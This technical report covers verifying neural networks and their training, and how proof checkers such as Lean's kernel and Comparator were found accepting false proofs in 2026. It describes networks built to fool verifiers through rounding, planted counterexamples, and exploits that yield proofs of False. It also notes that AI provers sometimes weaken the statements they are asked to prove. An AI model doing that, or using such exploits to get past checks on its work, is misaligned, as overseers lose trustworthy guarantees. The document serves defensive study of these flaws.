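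This project took more than two years of mostly manual work. AI helped with routine rewriting from mid-2025, but could not reliably construct whole proofs. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) gave a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger role. People chose the proof strategies and divided them into small lemmas, and the AI wrote the proofs. About 500 hours of supervised work produced about 30,000 lines of statistical learning theory.

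One of their theorems, the Efron–Stein inequality, limits how much a result Z varies when it depends on n independent inputs:

Var(Z) ≤ Σᵢ E[(Z − E⁽ⁱ⁾Z)²]

E⁽ⁱ⁾Z is the average of Z when input i varies and the others stay fixed. The only other assumption is that Z² has a finite average. If Z is the loss of a trained model and the inputs are its training examples, the inequality limits how much the loss varies from one random dataset to another, but it does not cover deliberate corruption.

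### What a proof about a real script would need

Abstract Gradient Training, which keeps every reachable parameter value inside a box, has a short soundness proof on paper. For a real script, the theorem would be

for every D′ in T(D) and every step t: θ_L(t) ≤ θ(t, D′, s) ≤ θ_U(t)

where θ(t, D′, s) is what the computer actually holds in memory after t steps. In exact arithmetic, with Δ_L and Δ_U as the limits on the average gradient Δ, the central step of the proof is

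θ_L − αΔ_U ≤ θ − αΔ ≤ θ_U − αΔ_L

A current prover should easily handle this and the algebra that bounds Δ. But the exact version of the theorem is false for a real script, because if the attacker can change nothing, the box is a single point and the script's rounded parameters will almost certainly fall outside it.

The update is easy to repair. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the inequality still holds if the box calculation uses the same operations as the script, in the same order. The sum of the gradients is harder to repair because Abstract Gradient Training groups them differently from the script, and grouping can change the rounded result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1.

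The rounding error for a batch of 10,000 examples can reach 0.06% of the sum of the gradients' sizes, according to a standard worst-case estimate. The box has to be at least this much wider at each step, and the extra width compounds like the other errors in interval arithmetic.

The table lists what the full proof would need and how much of it exists.

| Requirement | Status | What exists | What is lacking |
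|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the box update in exact arithmetic | Available | The necessary algebra, in Mathlib | Only the work of writing it up |
| Meaning of the training program | Partial | TorchLean's networks and training loops | A formal account of ordinary Python scripts, including data loading |
| Derivatives | Available | TorchLean's theorem, for the operations it supports | Proofs for any other operations the script uses |
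| Bounds on gradients over a whole box | Partial | Verified interval rules for many operations | A complete set for the gradient calculation |
| Rounding | Partial | TorchLean's model of basic 32-bit arithmetic | Other number formats, overflow, and functions such as exponentials |
| Graphics processors | Missing | Tests that compare the results with the formal model | A proof that the two agree |
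| Random numbers | Partial | Verified samplers for some distributions | A proof that corrupted data cannot change the starting parameters or data order |

The derivative theorem lets the proof use the mathematical formula for the gradient, which is much easier to bound than a long list of program steps. The theorem is less essential than it seems, though, because the box has to contain whatever the script computes, even if the script's gradients are wrong.

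Some of the missing program semantics already exists for other languages. Aeneas translates ordinary Rust code into Lean, and Microsoft uses it to verify a cryptographic library, according to the talk by Lean's developers. But training scripts are usually written in Python, and most of their heavy calculations run in separate libraries. TorchLean can import some PyTorch networks, but George and colleagues warn that exporting a network can lose parts of the program that did not run during the export.

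Graphics processors are the largest gap. They add numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next, so the same script with the same seed may return slightly different parameters. The formal model would have to allow every possible order, or the developer would have to use slower software that keeps the order the same.

Random numbers cause a subtler problem, because Abstract Gradient Training requires a fixed data order. A typical script shuffles its data by drawing a random permutation as long as the dataset. Even with the same seed, the permutation for 1,001 examples can be completely different from the one for 1,000, so an attacker could change every batch by adding a single example. A developer can prevent this by assigning each example to a batch using a rule that doesn't depend on the other examples.

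Preprocessing can break the guarantee in a similar way. Many scripts subtract the dataset's average from every input. Altering one example changes the average and so shifts all the others, but the theorem covers a change to only one. The developer could subtract an average fixed in advance or enlarge T(D) to include these shifts.

Verified random samplers matter more for claims that cover all random seeds, such as differential privacy. One known attack on privacy software exploited rounding errors in the noise. SampCert, which has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, avoids these errors by drawing whole numbers from exactly the right distribution. Amazon uses it in a service for sharing data privately.

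Even if every row of the table were complete, the theorem would apply only to the box. The verifier that checks the models inside the box would still need its own proof of soundness.

### Is the proof or the statement the bottleneck?

The main obstacle to verifying a training script is formulating the right statement to prove. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) distinguishes between translating a theorem into Lean and proving the Lean version. Lean's kernel can check the proof, but not whether the translation matches the original theorem.

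The clearest evidence comes from StochBench, a set of 450 problems on random processes that EUREKA attempted. It proved 111 of the 114 problems whose statements used existing definitions, or 97%. The other 336 involved objects that Mathlib does not define, so their statements had to assume the properties of those objects. EUREKA proved 72% of these, and the rest made up 93 of its 96 failures. The lower rate may also reflect problems that are harder in other ways. The mathematics of training with random batches belongs to this area, where Mathlib still has large gaps.

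ProofLoom reports the same difficulty with algorithms. Analyses of stochastic gradient methods usually assume that the gradient estimate is right on average at any fixed point x. The proof then applies this assumption at x_t, the point the algorithm has reached, which depends on the earlier random samples. This step is valid only if the new sample is independent of the earlier ones. If the Lean description of the algorithm omits how it draws its samples, no prover can complete the proof.

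A prover that gets stuck may change the statement it is trying to prove. ProofLoom therefore uses a second AI, called Judge, to reject changes that add unsupported assumptions or weaken the theorem. In 43 difficult cases, the full system proposed one incorrect repair, compared with six without Judge. Judge can be wrong, so people still need to read the final statement.

Most benchmarks avoid this problem by supplying the specification. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), only two Lean benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA, cover every step from a plain-language description to a verified program. High scores on other benchmarks show that AI can prove a given statement, but they are weaker evidence that it can choose the right statement to prove.

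Finding proofs still takes effort in large projects. Lwin's largest example, a proof about a logical system similar to Lean's own, is about 28,600 lines long, and the AI needed strategic guidance from a person. Another project used 39,000 lines of Lean to verify part of the compiler for Move, a language for financial contracts. The work took 27 working days with AI help, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and a person had to devise the new proof strategies. Lean also slows down on long programs, although its developers are building a faster framework for verifying them.

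Verifying a training script could be a project of similar size. AI could probably write most of the proofs, but only after someone had specified how the script handles its data and how the hardware rounds and adds numbers. A precise model of one widely used GPU library would therefore help more than a better prover would.

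## Can the programs that verify neural networks be trusted?

Neural network verifiers are usually right, but nobody has proved that the leading ones are free of errors, and nearly all of them reason about an idealised network instead of the one that runs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that counted as wrong. Ladner and colleagues report one wrong answer for the winner, α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an unfinished program with a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, the AI-written runner-up, had none. The counts include cases where a verifier reported a failure without a valid counterexample, which is less dangerous than a false proof. The competition awarded 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one.

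The true number of errors could be higher. The organisers rarely know the right answer beforehand, so they can usually reject a proof only if another program finds a counterexample. An entrant called SobolBox looks for the network's extreme outputs by sampling and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer says that these proofs are unsound. Yet SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs, and only two of its answers counted as wrong. Most of the 204 properties probably hold, but SobolBox did not prove any of them.

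### Errors in the code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe three flaws in an earlier program by Leino and colleagues. That program does not follow a region of inputs through the network. It calculates in advance a number L_ij, which limits how fast the difference between the scores for labels i and j can change as the input moves. If j is the leading label, the program certifies the answer within distance r when

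f_j(x) − f_i(x) > r · L_ij, for every other label i

For example, if the lead is 3 and L_ij is 5, the answer is safe for any r below 0.6. The distance r is the straight-line distance over all the pixels together, not a limit on each pixel.

The rule is correct, but the program sometimes calculated L_ij wrongly. It repeatedly multiplied a vector by a layer's weights and divided the result by its length to rescale it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it first added one billionth to the length. If the true length was one ten-billionth, the rescaled vector had length 1/11 instead of 1, and L_ij could end up too small.

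An attacker can exploit this by making one layer's weights very small and the next layer's correspondingly large, which leaves the true L_ij almost unchanged. Tobler and colleagues did this to an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits that was not trained for robustness. Leino's program reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. Attacks within that distance then changed the label of 8,682 of the images it had certified.

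Another error was that the program certified the answer at every distance when all the labels had equal scores, although such an input lies exactly on the border between labels. The third error came from rounding. When weights were close to the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic normally handles, L_ij was rounded to 0, and the program again certified everything.

### Planting counterexamples

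Developers can look for such errors by running a verifier on problems with known answers. One set in the competition, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logic puzzles as small networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution, and half of the puzzles have one.

Many verifiers start with a quick attack and stop if it succeeds, so a counterexample that is easy to find never tests the code that constructs proofs. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small networks to misclassify a few chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined closely, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest input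 with the correct label.

A verifier that proves robustness around one of these inputs must have a bug. On two networks with average pooling, which replaces blocks of values with their averages, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly reported robustness in all ten cases when they split on ReLUs. They made fewer errors when they split the input region instead. A 2023 version of Marabou, another verifier, wrongly reported robustness in 29 of 30 cases on three other networks. PyRAT and a 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, although neither could handle the transformers in the set.

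The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a shared library, auto_LiRPA, which handled average pooling as if the blocks never overlapped or had gaps between them. Its developers corrected this after seeing the test cases. Until then, agreement between the two verifiers was weak evidence for networks of this kind, because both relied on the same faulty code.

In the 2023 competition, Marabou's results listed every problem in a set on vision transformers as proved. No entrant found a counterexample, and the organisers discovered only later that these results were unsound. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

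The competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench in which every problem has a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Developers therefore know the right answers in advance. Zhou and colleagues had mixed ordinary problems into the original benchmark to prevent this.

### Exact arithmetic and real hardware

A verifier with no coding errors can still be wrong about the deployed network. Most proofs treat weights and scores as real numbers, but the deployed network rounds them, so its results can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. The same is true of a training script.

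Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a network's margin, the correct label's score minus another label's score, is the sum of 4, 4, 2, 1000 and −1000.

| Order of addition | Running total | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 2, 1000, −1000 | 4, 8, 10, 1010, 10 | 10 |
| 1000, 4, 4, 2, −1000 | 1000, 1000, 1000, 1000, 0 | 0 |

In the second row, 1000 + 4 = 1004 rounds back to 1000, and the other small numbers vanish in the same way. As a result, the correct label only ties, though it wins in the first case. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens with larger numbers.

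A verifier can round its lower limits down and its upper limits up so that its own rounding cannot make a bound false, but this does not protect against a computer that adds the numbers in a different order. If the verifier adds in the first order, no rounding occurs and it computes a margin of exactly 10. That margin is correct in exact arithmetic but wrong on a computer that uses the second order. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the computer processes at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

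Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce on its actual hardware and software. They proved that the common bounding methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

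Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network. If the order can vary, the verifier needs an order that gives the lowest possible result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always do this, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard.

One test of existing verifiers used a digit classifier altered so that its behaviour depended on how the computer did its arithmetic. Depending on the setup, an altered network could label 98.11% of test images correctly or only 0.11%. The test covered eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, MN-BaB, MIPVerify and DeepPoly, in ten configurations.

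| What the altered behaviour depended on | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 10 |

None of the verifiers was practically sound, and Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight setups they tried, so its danger remains theoretical, but the network that depended on precision did misbehave as designed. All of these networks were built to deceive verifiers. In an honestly trained network, most margins are probably much larger than the rounding error, so the problem matters most when a model comes from a supplier the user does not trust.

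Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because the network would still round. Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, but they expect one to need strong assumptions about deployment, such as a fixed order of operations. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit.

The competition's judges used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one program could prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample to a slightly different one. Since 2026, the input has to meet the limits exactly, and the judges run the network with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the counterexample earns points but does not count against a program that claimed a proof. Ladner and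 colleagues call this a compromise because the fixed software also rounds.

### Certificates that a simple program can check

One remedy is for the verifier to supply evidence for each answer. If it reports that a network fails, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it. If it reports that no counterexample exists, it needs to supply a proof.

For linear constraints, such a proof can be very short. Suppose a counterexample would have to satisfy

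x + 2y ≥ 7
2x + 4y ≤ 10

Doubling the first inequality gives 2x + 4y ≥ 14, which contradicts the second. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the whole certificate, because anyone can multiply the inequalities by them and see the contradiction.

In general, write all the constraints as Az ≤ b, where z lists the unknowns. A certificate is a list of multipliers w, none of them negative, for which

wᵀA = 0 and wᵀb < 0

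Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives 0 ≤ wᵀb, which is false because wᵀb is negative. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. A solver is needed to find them, but a small program can check them by multiplying and adding exact fractions. If rounding leads the solver to the wrong multipliers, the checker rejects them.

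A network with ReLUs is not linear, so the proof also needs a tree of cases. For example, the small network from the section on certified training computes y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), and the claim might be that y never reaches 1.1 when x is between 0 and 2.

- If the second ReLU is off, then y = x and x ≤ 1. A counterexample would need x ≥ 1.1, or −x ≤ −1.1. Adding the two inequalities, with multipliers 1 and 1, gives 0 ≤ −0.1.
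- If it is on, then y = 1, and a counterexample would need 1 ≥ 1.1.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and that each one leads to a contradiction.

Marabou can produce proofs of this kind, but they can be very large because every case needs its own list of multipliers. Marabou also records lemmas, which are tighter limits it deduces along the way. For example, if relu(b) is at most 5, then b is at most 5. Each lemma needs its own proof, and many lemmas turn out to be unnecessary.

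Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove unnecessary lemmas from proofs. Their program works backward from the contradiction in each case to find the lemmas needed to reach it, and deletes the rest. It also looks for ways to prove each step from fewer lemmas. Depending on the set of problems, the best version made proofs 37–82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30–88%, but verification took 7–20% longer.

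Size is one drawback of producing proofs. Another, according to Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, is that the verifier has to switch off any speed-up its proof format does not support. One such speed-up is abstraction, in which the verifier analyses a smaller network in place of the original. A program called CORA does this by merging neurons with similar bounds, then replacing fixed biases in the next layer with intervals wide enough to cover the error.

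Elboher and colleagues propose a certificate in two parts. One proves that the smaller network has the desired property, and the other proves that the property carries over to the original network. They expect much smaller proofs, but they left a full implementation and experiments for later.

With certificates, users no longer have to trust the verifier's search, but they still have to trust the checker and the constraints it receives. If a verifier misreads an average-pooling layer, as auto_LiRPA did, and passes the resulting constraints to the checker, the multipliers could be a valid proof about the wrong network. A checker can avoid this by deriving the constraints directly from the network file. The constraints also describe exact arithmetic, so a certificate does not make a verifier practically sound. Even so, compulsory proofs would make false claims like SobolBox's easy to reject,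 and Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Proving the verifier's own code correct

The other remedy is to prove once that the verifier's code gives only correct answers. Users then do not need a certificate for each answer, but developers have to repair the proof whenever they change the code. Proving an entire large verifier correct is impractical, so researchers have applied this method to simpler programs and to parts of larger ones.

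Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, using the same rule as Leino's program. The rule requires a limit on ‖M‖, the greatest factor by which a layer's weight matrix M can stretch a vector. Leino's method approaches this number from below, so stopping early gives an unsafe value. The new one, Gram iteration, approaches it from above. Starting from M₀ = M, it repeatedly computes

M_(k+1) = M_kᵀ M_k

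and after n rounds it uses the bound

‖M‖ ≤ (‖M_n‖_F)^(1/2ⁿ)

where ‖M_n‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. For the two-by-two identity matrix, which does not stretch anything, the true value is 1. The bound is 1.414 at the start, 1.011 after five rounds and 1.0002 after eleven. Stopping early makes the bound looser but never false. The program rounds some intermediate results to keep the numbers manageable, and it adds a proven limit on the resulting error.

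The Dafny proof shows that if the program certifies an answer, every input within distance r of the original input receives the same label. The program calculates with exact fractions, so it introduces no rounding errors that could invalidate this guarantee.

| Images | Distance r | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust | Correct and certified | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
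| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The proven program is nearly as precise as Leino's, which certified at most 0.3 percentage points more on the same networks. Once the bounds are ready, the proven program takes about eight milliseconds to certify an answer, whatever the size of the network.

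However, the theorem assumes that the scores it receives are the network's exact outputs, while a deployed network produces rounded ones. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which is one reason for the low accuracy on photographs. Tobler and colleagues also assumed several facts from linear algebra, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, without proving them in Dafny. These facts are well established, but an error in writing one down could let Dafny accept a false theorem.

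Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, verified one part of VERAPAK, a program that divides a region of inputs into boxes and passes each box to another verifier. If that verifier cannot settle a box, VERAPAK divides the box again. A faulty division could skip some inputs, and VERAPAK might then report the whole region as safe without checking all of it.

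They modeled VERAPAK's dividing procedure in Dafny and proved that the new boxes lie inside the old one, do not overlap, and have the same total volume. They also proved that the process ends. With real numbers it could go on forever, so the model limits how many more times each box can be divided, based on the smallest gap between 32-bit floating-point numbers. This guarantee is weak in practice, because VERAPAK could satisfy the theorem and still run for longer than anyone would wait. Halving an interval of length 1 down to that gap takes 149 steps, and a digit image has 784 pixels, so the limit allows 116,816 successive divisions.

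The proof does not establish that the other verifier is correct. It also assumes that a sorting function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, behaves as documented. The proof applies to the Dafny model, which uses real numbers, while VERAPAK itself is a Python program that rounds numbers.

To address this last gap, Davis and colleagues turned the conditions in the Dafny proof into checks on the Python code. They ran 100,000 varied inputs through each function they tested and found no violations. The checks allow a relative error of one in 10,000, because exact comparisons would raise false alarms, so they could miss small gaps between boxes. If the published procedure divides the interval from 0 to 1 into tenths in 64-bit arithmetic, the sixth piece ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless because no 64-bit number lies between the two, but the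 tests could also miss a wider one.

### The solver behind Dafny

Both proofs depend on Z3, the program that does most of Dafny's reasoning. Z3 is an SMT solver, which means it looks for values that satisfy a logical formula involving arithmetic, lists and other kinds of data. To check a program, Dafny generates formulas that are meant to have a solution whenever the program can violate its specification. If Z3 reports that none of them has a solution, Dafny accepts the program.

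Z3 is a large, unverified program, and in ordinary use Dafny does not recheck Z3's answers with a small kernel like Lean's. If a bug caused Z3 to miss a solution, Dafny could approve a faulty certifier. Errors in the generated formulas, or in the compiler that turns Dafny code into an executable program, could also undermine the guarantee. A Farkas certificate requires less trust because its checker needs little more than arithmetic.

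Most of the problems that Davis and colleagues had with Z3 could make Dafny reject a correct program but not accept a wrong one. Multiplication and division of real numbers made Z3 slow and unpredictable, and a proof that had passed could fail after a change to an unrelated part of the code. Z3 could also fail to use a statement about all elements of a list if it found no cue for applying it. These problems slowed developers down, and much of the 400-line model is there to guide the solver, with only about 100 lines describing the procedure itself.

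Many SMT solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check. If a verification tool required such proofs, its users would not need to trust the solver, only the proof checker and the translation into formulas.

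## What has gone wrong inside proof checkers?

In 2026, people working with AI models found at least 15 ways to make a proof checker accept something false. Seven were in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly named Coq. The rest were in Lean's official kernel or in other programs that check Lean proofs.

People usually demonstrate such a bug by getting the checker to accept a proof of False, a statement that by definition has no proof. False implies every statement, so anyone with such a proof can turn it into a proof of any theorem.

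Lean treats a statement as a type. To check a proof term, the kernel works out the term's type, part by part, and compares the result with the statement. Most of the bugs occurred because the kernel did not examine a part or got a comparison wrong.

According to Broekhoff (2025), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, which appeared in 2017, and advocates of Lean cited its simple foundations and several external checkers as reasons to trust it. Lean 4 followed in 2023 and added several extensions to the kernel.

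### March and July: the first kernel bugs

In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, look for bugs using tips from experts. It produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean. Nanoda, written in Rust by Chris Bailey, and lean4lean, written in Lean, both check Lean proofs without using the official kernel. The search did not find any bugs in the official kernel, but other people did four months later.

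On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the middle of a proof, Lean uses temporary names for assumptions, as in "let h be a proof of p". A finished proof must not contain these names, because it could then depend on an unjustified assumption. The kernel checked for them in definitions and theorems but not in opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

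Exploiting the gap required a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, and according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1, such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be written to deceive.

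### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug did affect Comparator. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" written with AI help. It had no gaps and passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Kumar published it partly to promote a company that uses a different kind of checker, one with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

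skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted long extracts from an account of the bug by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The missing check concerned nested inductive types. A programmer defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is nested, because trees occur inside another type, the list.

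To handle a nested type, the kernel makes a specialized copy of the outer type. Some outer types have a phantom parameter, which none of their contents mention. The copy left out phantom parameters, so the kernel never checked what was in them, and an attacker could put an invalid expression there. Lean's front end, which translates source code for the kernel, does check phantom parameters, so the attacker had to use a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel.

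Nanoda also checked that position, but the old version had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and the fix came out a week before the report about Lean. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the position that the official kernel did not check.

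Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

Lean4lean had the same gap as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is translated from the official code. This suggests that the gap was not new and that the search in March had missed it.

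### August: more routes to False

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, from 10 August, list the two July fixes and ten other changes to the kernel and the code around it. Three of the ten fixed further soundness bugs. In one of these, the kernel did not always recognise that a type might turn out to be a proposition. This bug could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

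Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so its kernel must not let anyone extract data from a proof. If someone could wrap the numbers 0 and 1 as two proofs of one proposition and later unwrap them, 0 would have to equal 1, which is a contradiction.

On 21 August, Lean's developers fixed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam, who co-developed Certigrad and now works at OpenAI, had found all three with OpenAI's internal models and reported them. The notes for Lean 4.33.1 describe each one.

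One bug was another failure to separate proofs from data. The kernel has to determine whether a value is a proof before it lets an expression take a field out of it. When the kernel couldn't tell, it assumed the value was not a proof and skipped the safeguard, which let it accept a false proof. Nanoda accepted the same proof. The kernel now rejects the expression when it can't tell.

Another bug came from a shortcut for saving time. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts different expressions as equal, but it can fail to recognise equal ones. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The shortcut grouped expressions already found equal, so after confirming the first two equalities, the kernel would accept the third. Every equality it accepted was correct, but the result of a check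 now depended on the order in which checks were run. A specially built input used this to make the kernel generate an induction rule that did not compute what its type specified. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for this bug, and nanoda rejected both.

The last was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for programs written in Lean. The runtime counts how many places refer to each object and frees the object's memory when the count falls to zero. The counter had only 32 bits, so an attacker could overflow it on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The runtime would then free memory still in use, and the attacker could turn the resulting corruption into a proof of False. Nanoda does not use this runtime, so it was not affected.

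The same release required a newer version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large whole numbers, because older versions sometimes gave wrong results. The kernel also began checking the induction rules it generates, which it had previously accepted without checking.

According to the September notes for Lean 4.34.0, all three of Selsam's routes need deliberately constructed input. These routes therefore matter much more to people who check proofs from untrusted sources than to mathematicians who run only their own files.

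### September: a fault outside the kernel

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault that the security company found while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6. The fault involved a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an astronomically distant position, the function should return an empty text according to its mathematical definition, but the compiled code returned the entire original text.

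A Lean proof can use either version, so it could show that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and deduce Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. Trail of Bits' proof of this kind fits in a screenshot, while Anthropic's genuine Lean proof of the theorem has 13 million lines.

The false proof was easy to detect. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one included an axiom that Lean adds whenever a proof relies on compiled code. A user who permits only Lean's three standard axioms, as the EUREKA prover does, would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error about three hours after the report and the disagreement within five days.

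De Moura describes the Collatz bug as an error in the program, not in Lean's logic, and the other Lean bugs appear to be of the same kind. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that even if the kernel had no errors, users would still rely on the logic being consistent.

### Did independent kernels help?

In March, de Moura argued that independent kernels protect Lean because an attacker would have to defeat several at once. In a June talk, Lean's developers still presented having several kernels as a safeguard. The bugs that followed tested this argument.

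| Bug | Official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter (Collatz) | Accepted a false proof | An older version accepted it, through an unrelated bug | Had the same bug |
| Failure to recognise a proof | Accepted a false proof | Accepted the same proof | Probably not affected |
| Equality answers that depended on order | Accepted false proofs | Rejected them | Not reported |
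| Memory counter | Accepted a false proof | Not affected | Not reported |

An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have stopped three of these four attacks, so a second kernel is well worth running. After the Collatz case, de Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each program, but that users need current versions of both. That was reasonable in July, but in August one false proof got past both kernels, and updating nanoda beforehand would not have helped.

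Ports offer the least protection because a translation reproduces the original's behavior, including its missing checks. Comparing the two line by line won't reveal these omissions, since the code matches.

Writing a kernel from scratch helps more, but it can still share errors with the official kernel. Lean's logic has no complete written definition separate from the code, so a developer who is unsure about an unusual case will probably check what the official kernel does, and may copy its mistake. Kernels can also share a fault in the software they run on. Lean4lean is written in Lean, so it uses the same runtime as the official kernel, and a memory error in that runtime could affect both.

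### Why the probabilities do not multiply

Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one flawed proof in 10,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same flawed proof only once in 100 million. In general, if kernel i accepts a flawed proof with probability pᵢ, then

Pr[all k kernels accept] = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k

This is correct for flawed proofs that arise by accident, such as honest mistakes, provided that the kernels fail for unrelated reasons.

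An attacker chooses the proof. Let Fᵢ be the set of false proofs that kernel i accepts. The attack succeeds if the attacker can find even one proof in

F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ F_k

Once an attacker knows how to build a flawed proof that a checker accepts, it doesn't matter how rare such proofs are. The Collatz disproof relied on two unrelated bugs. A flawed proof picked at random would almost never have triggered both, but Kumar's did every time anyone ran it.

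Extra kernels still make an attacker's work harder, but they add to the time needed rather than multiplying it. If a model needs 100 hours to find a bug in one kernel and 200 hours to find a bug in another, it needs 300 hours to find both, plus the time to combine them in one proof. Combining them is sometimes impossible, because one kernel may reject the expression that exploits the other's bug. But if the kernels share a bug, the attacker needs to find only that one.

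A more careful defender might instead multiply the probabilities that each kernel contains a bug an attacker can find. This also requires independence, and Breitner's explanation for the timing of the Collatz bugs suggests why it may fail. Suppose that in an ordinary month the chance of someone finding a usable bug in a given kernel is 1%, but that in one month out of ten a much stronger AI model comes out and the chance rises to 50%. The average is

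0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

Multiplying this figure by itself gives a 0.35% chance that two kernels are vulnerable in the same month. The true chance is

0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (50%)² ≈ 2.5%

or about seven times as high, even though the two kernels have no code in common and, within any given month, fail independently. A new model puts every kernel at risk at once.

### Comparator and exported proofs

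Some attacks succeed before a proof reaches any kernel. A file can change Lean's notation, run other programs and write to the disk while Lean processes it. It could display one theorem and have Lean record another. Lean's *Comparator* is designed to prevent this. The user supplies a trusted file that states the theorem without a proof, and a stranger supplies a file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator then does the following.

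1. It has Lean process each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's code can change on the computer.
2. It exports the results as plain lists of definitions, statements and proof terms. Comparator avoids loading Lean's own compiled files, because an attacker could use them to interfere with its memory.
3. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition used in stating it, is the same in both lists.
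4. It confirms that the proof depends only on permitted axioms.
5. It sends the stranger's list to Lean's kernel and, if the user has switched this on, to nanoda.

The exported list cannot run code, so it blocks any attack that needs a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, including the one Hulin found. It did not block the Collatz attack, because the invalid expression was part of the exported proof.

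According to Comparator's documentation, users still have to trust that the sandbox works and that everything the trusted file imports is genuine. They must also not have opened the stranger's file beforehand. With nanoda switched on, they also rely on at least one of Lean's kernel and nanoda being correct, and neither was correct until late July. Nanoda is optional, and the example configuration leaves it off.

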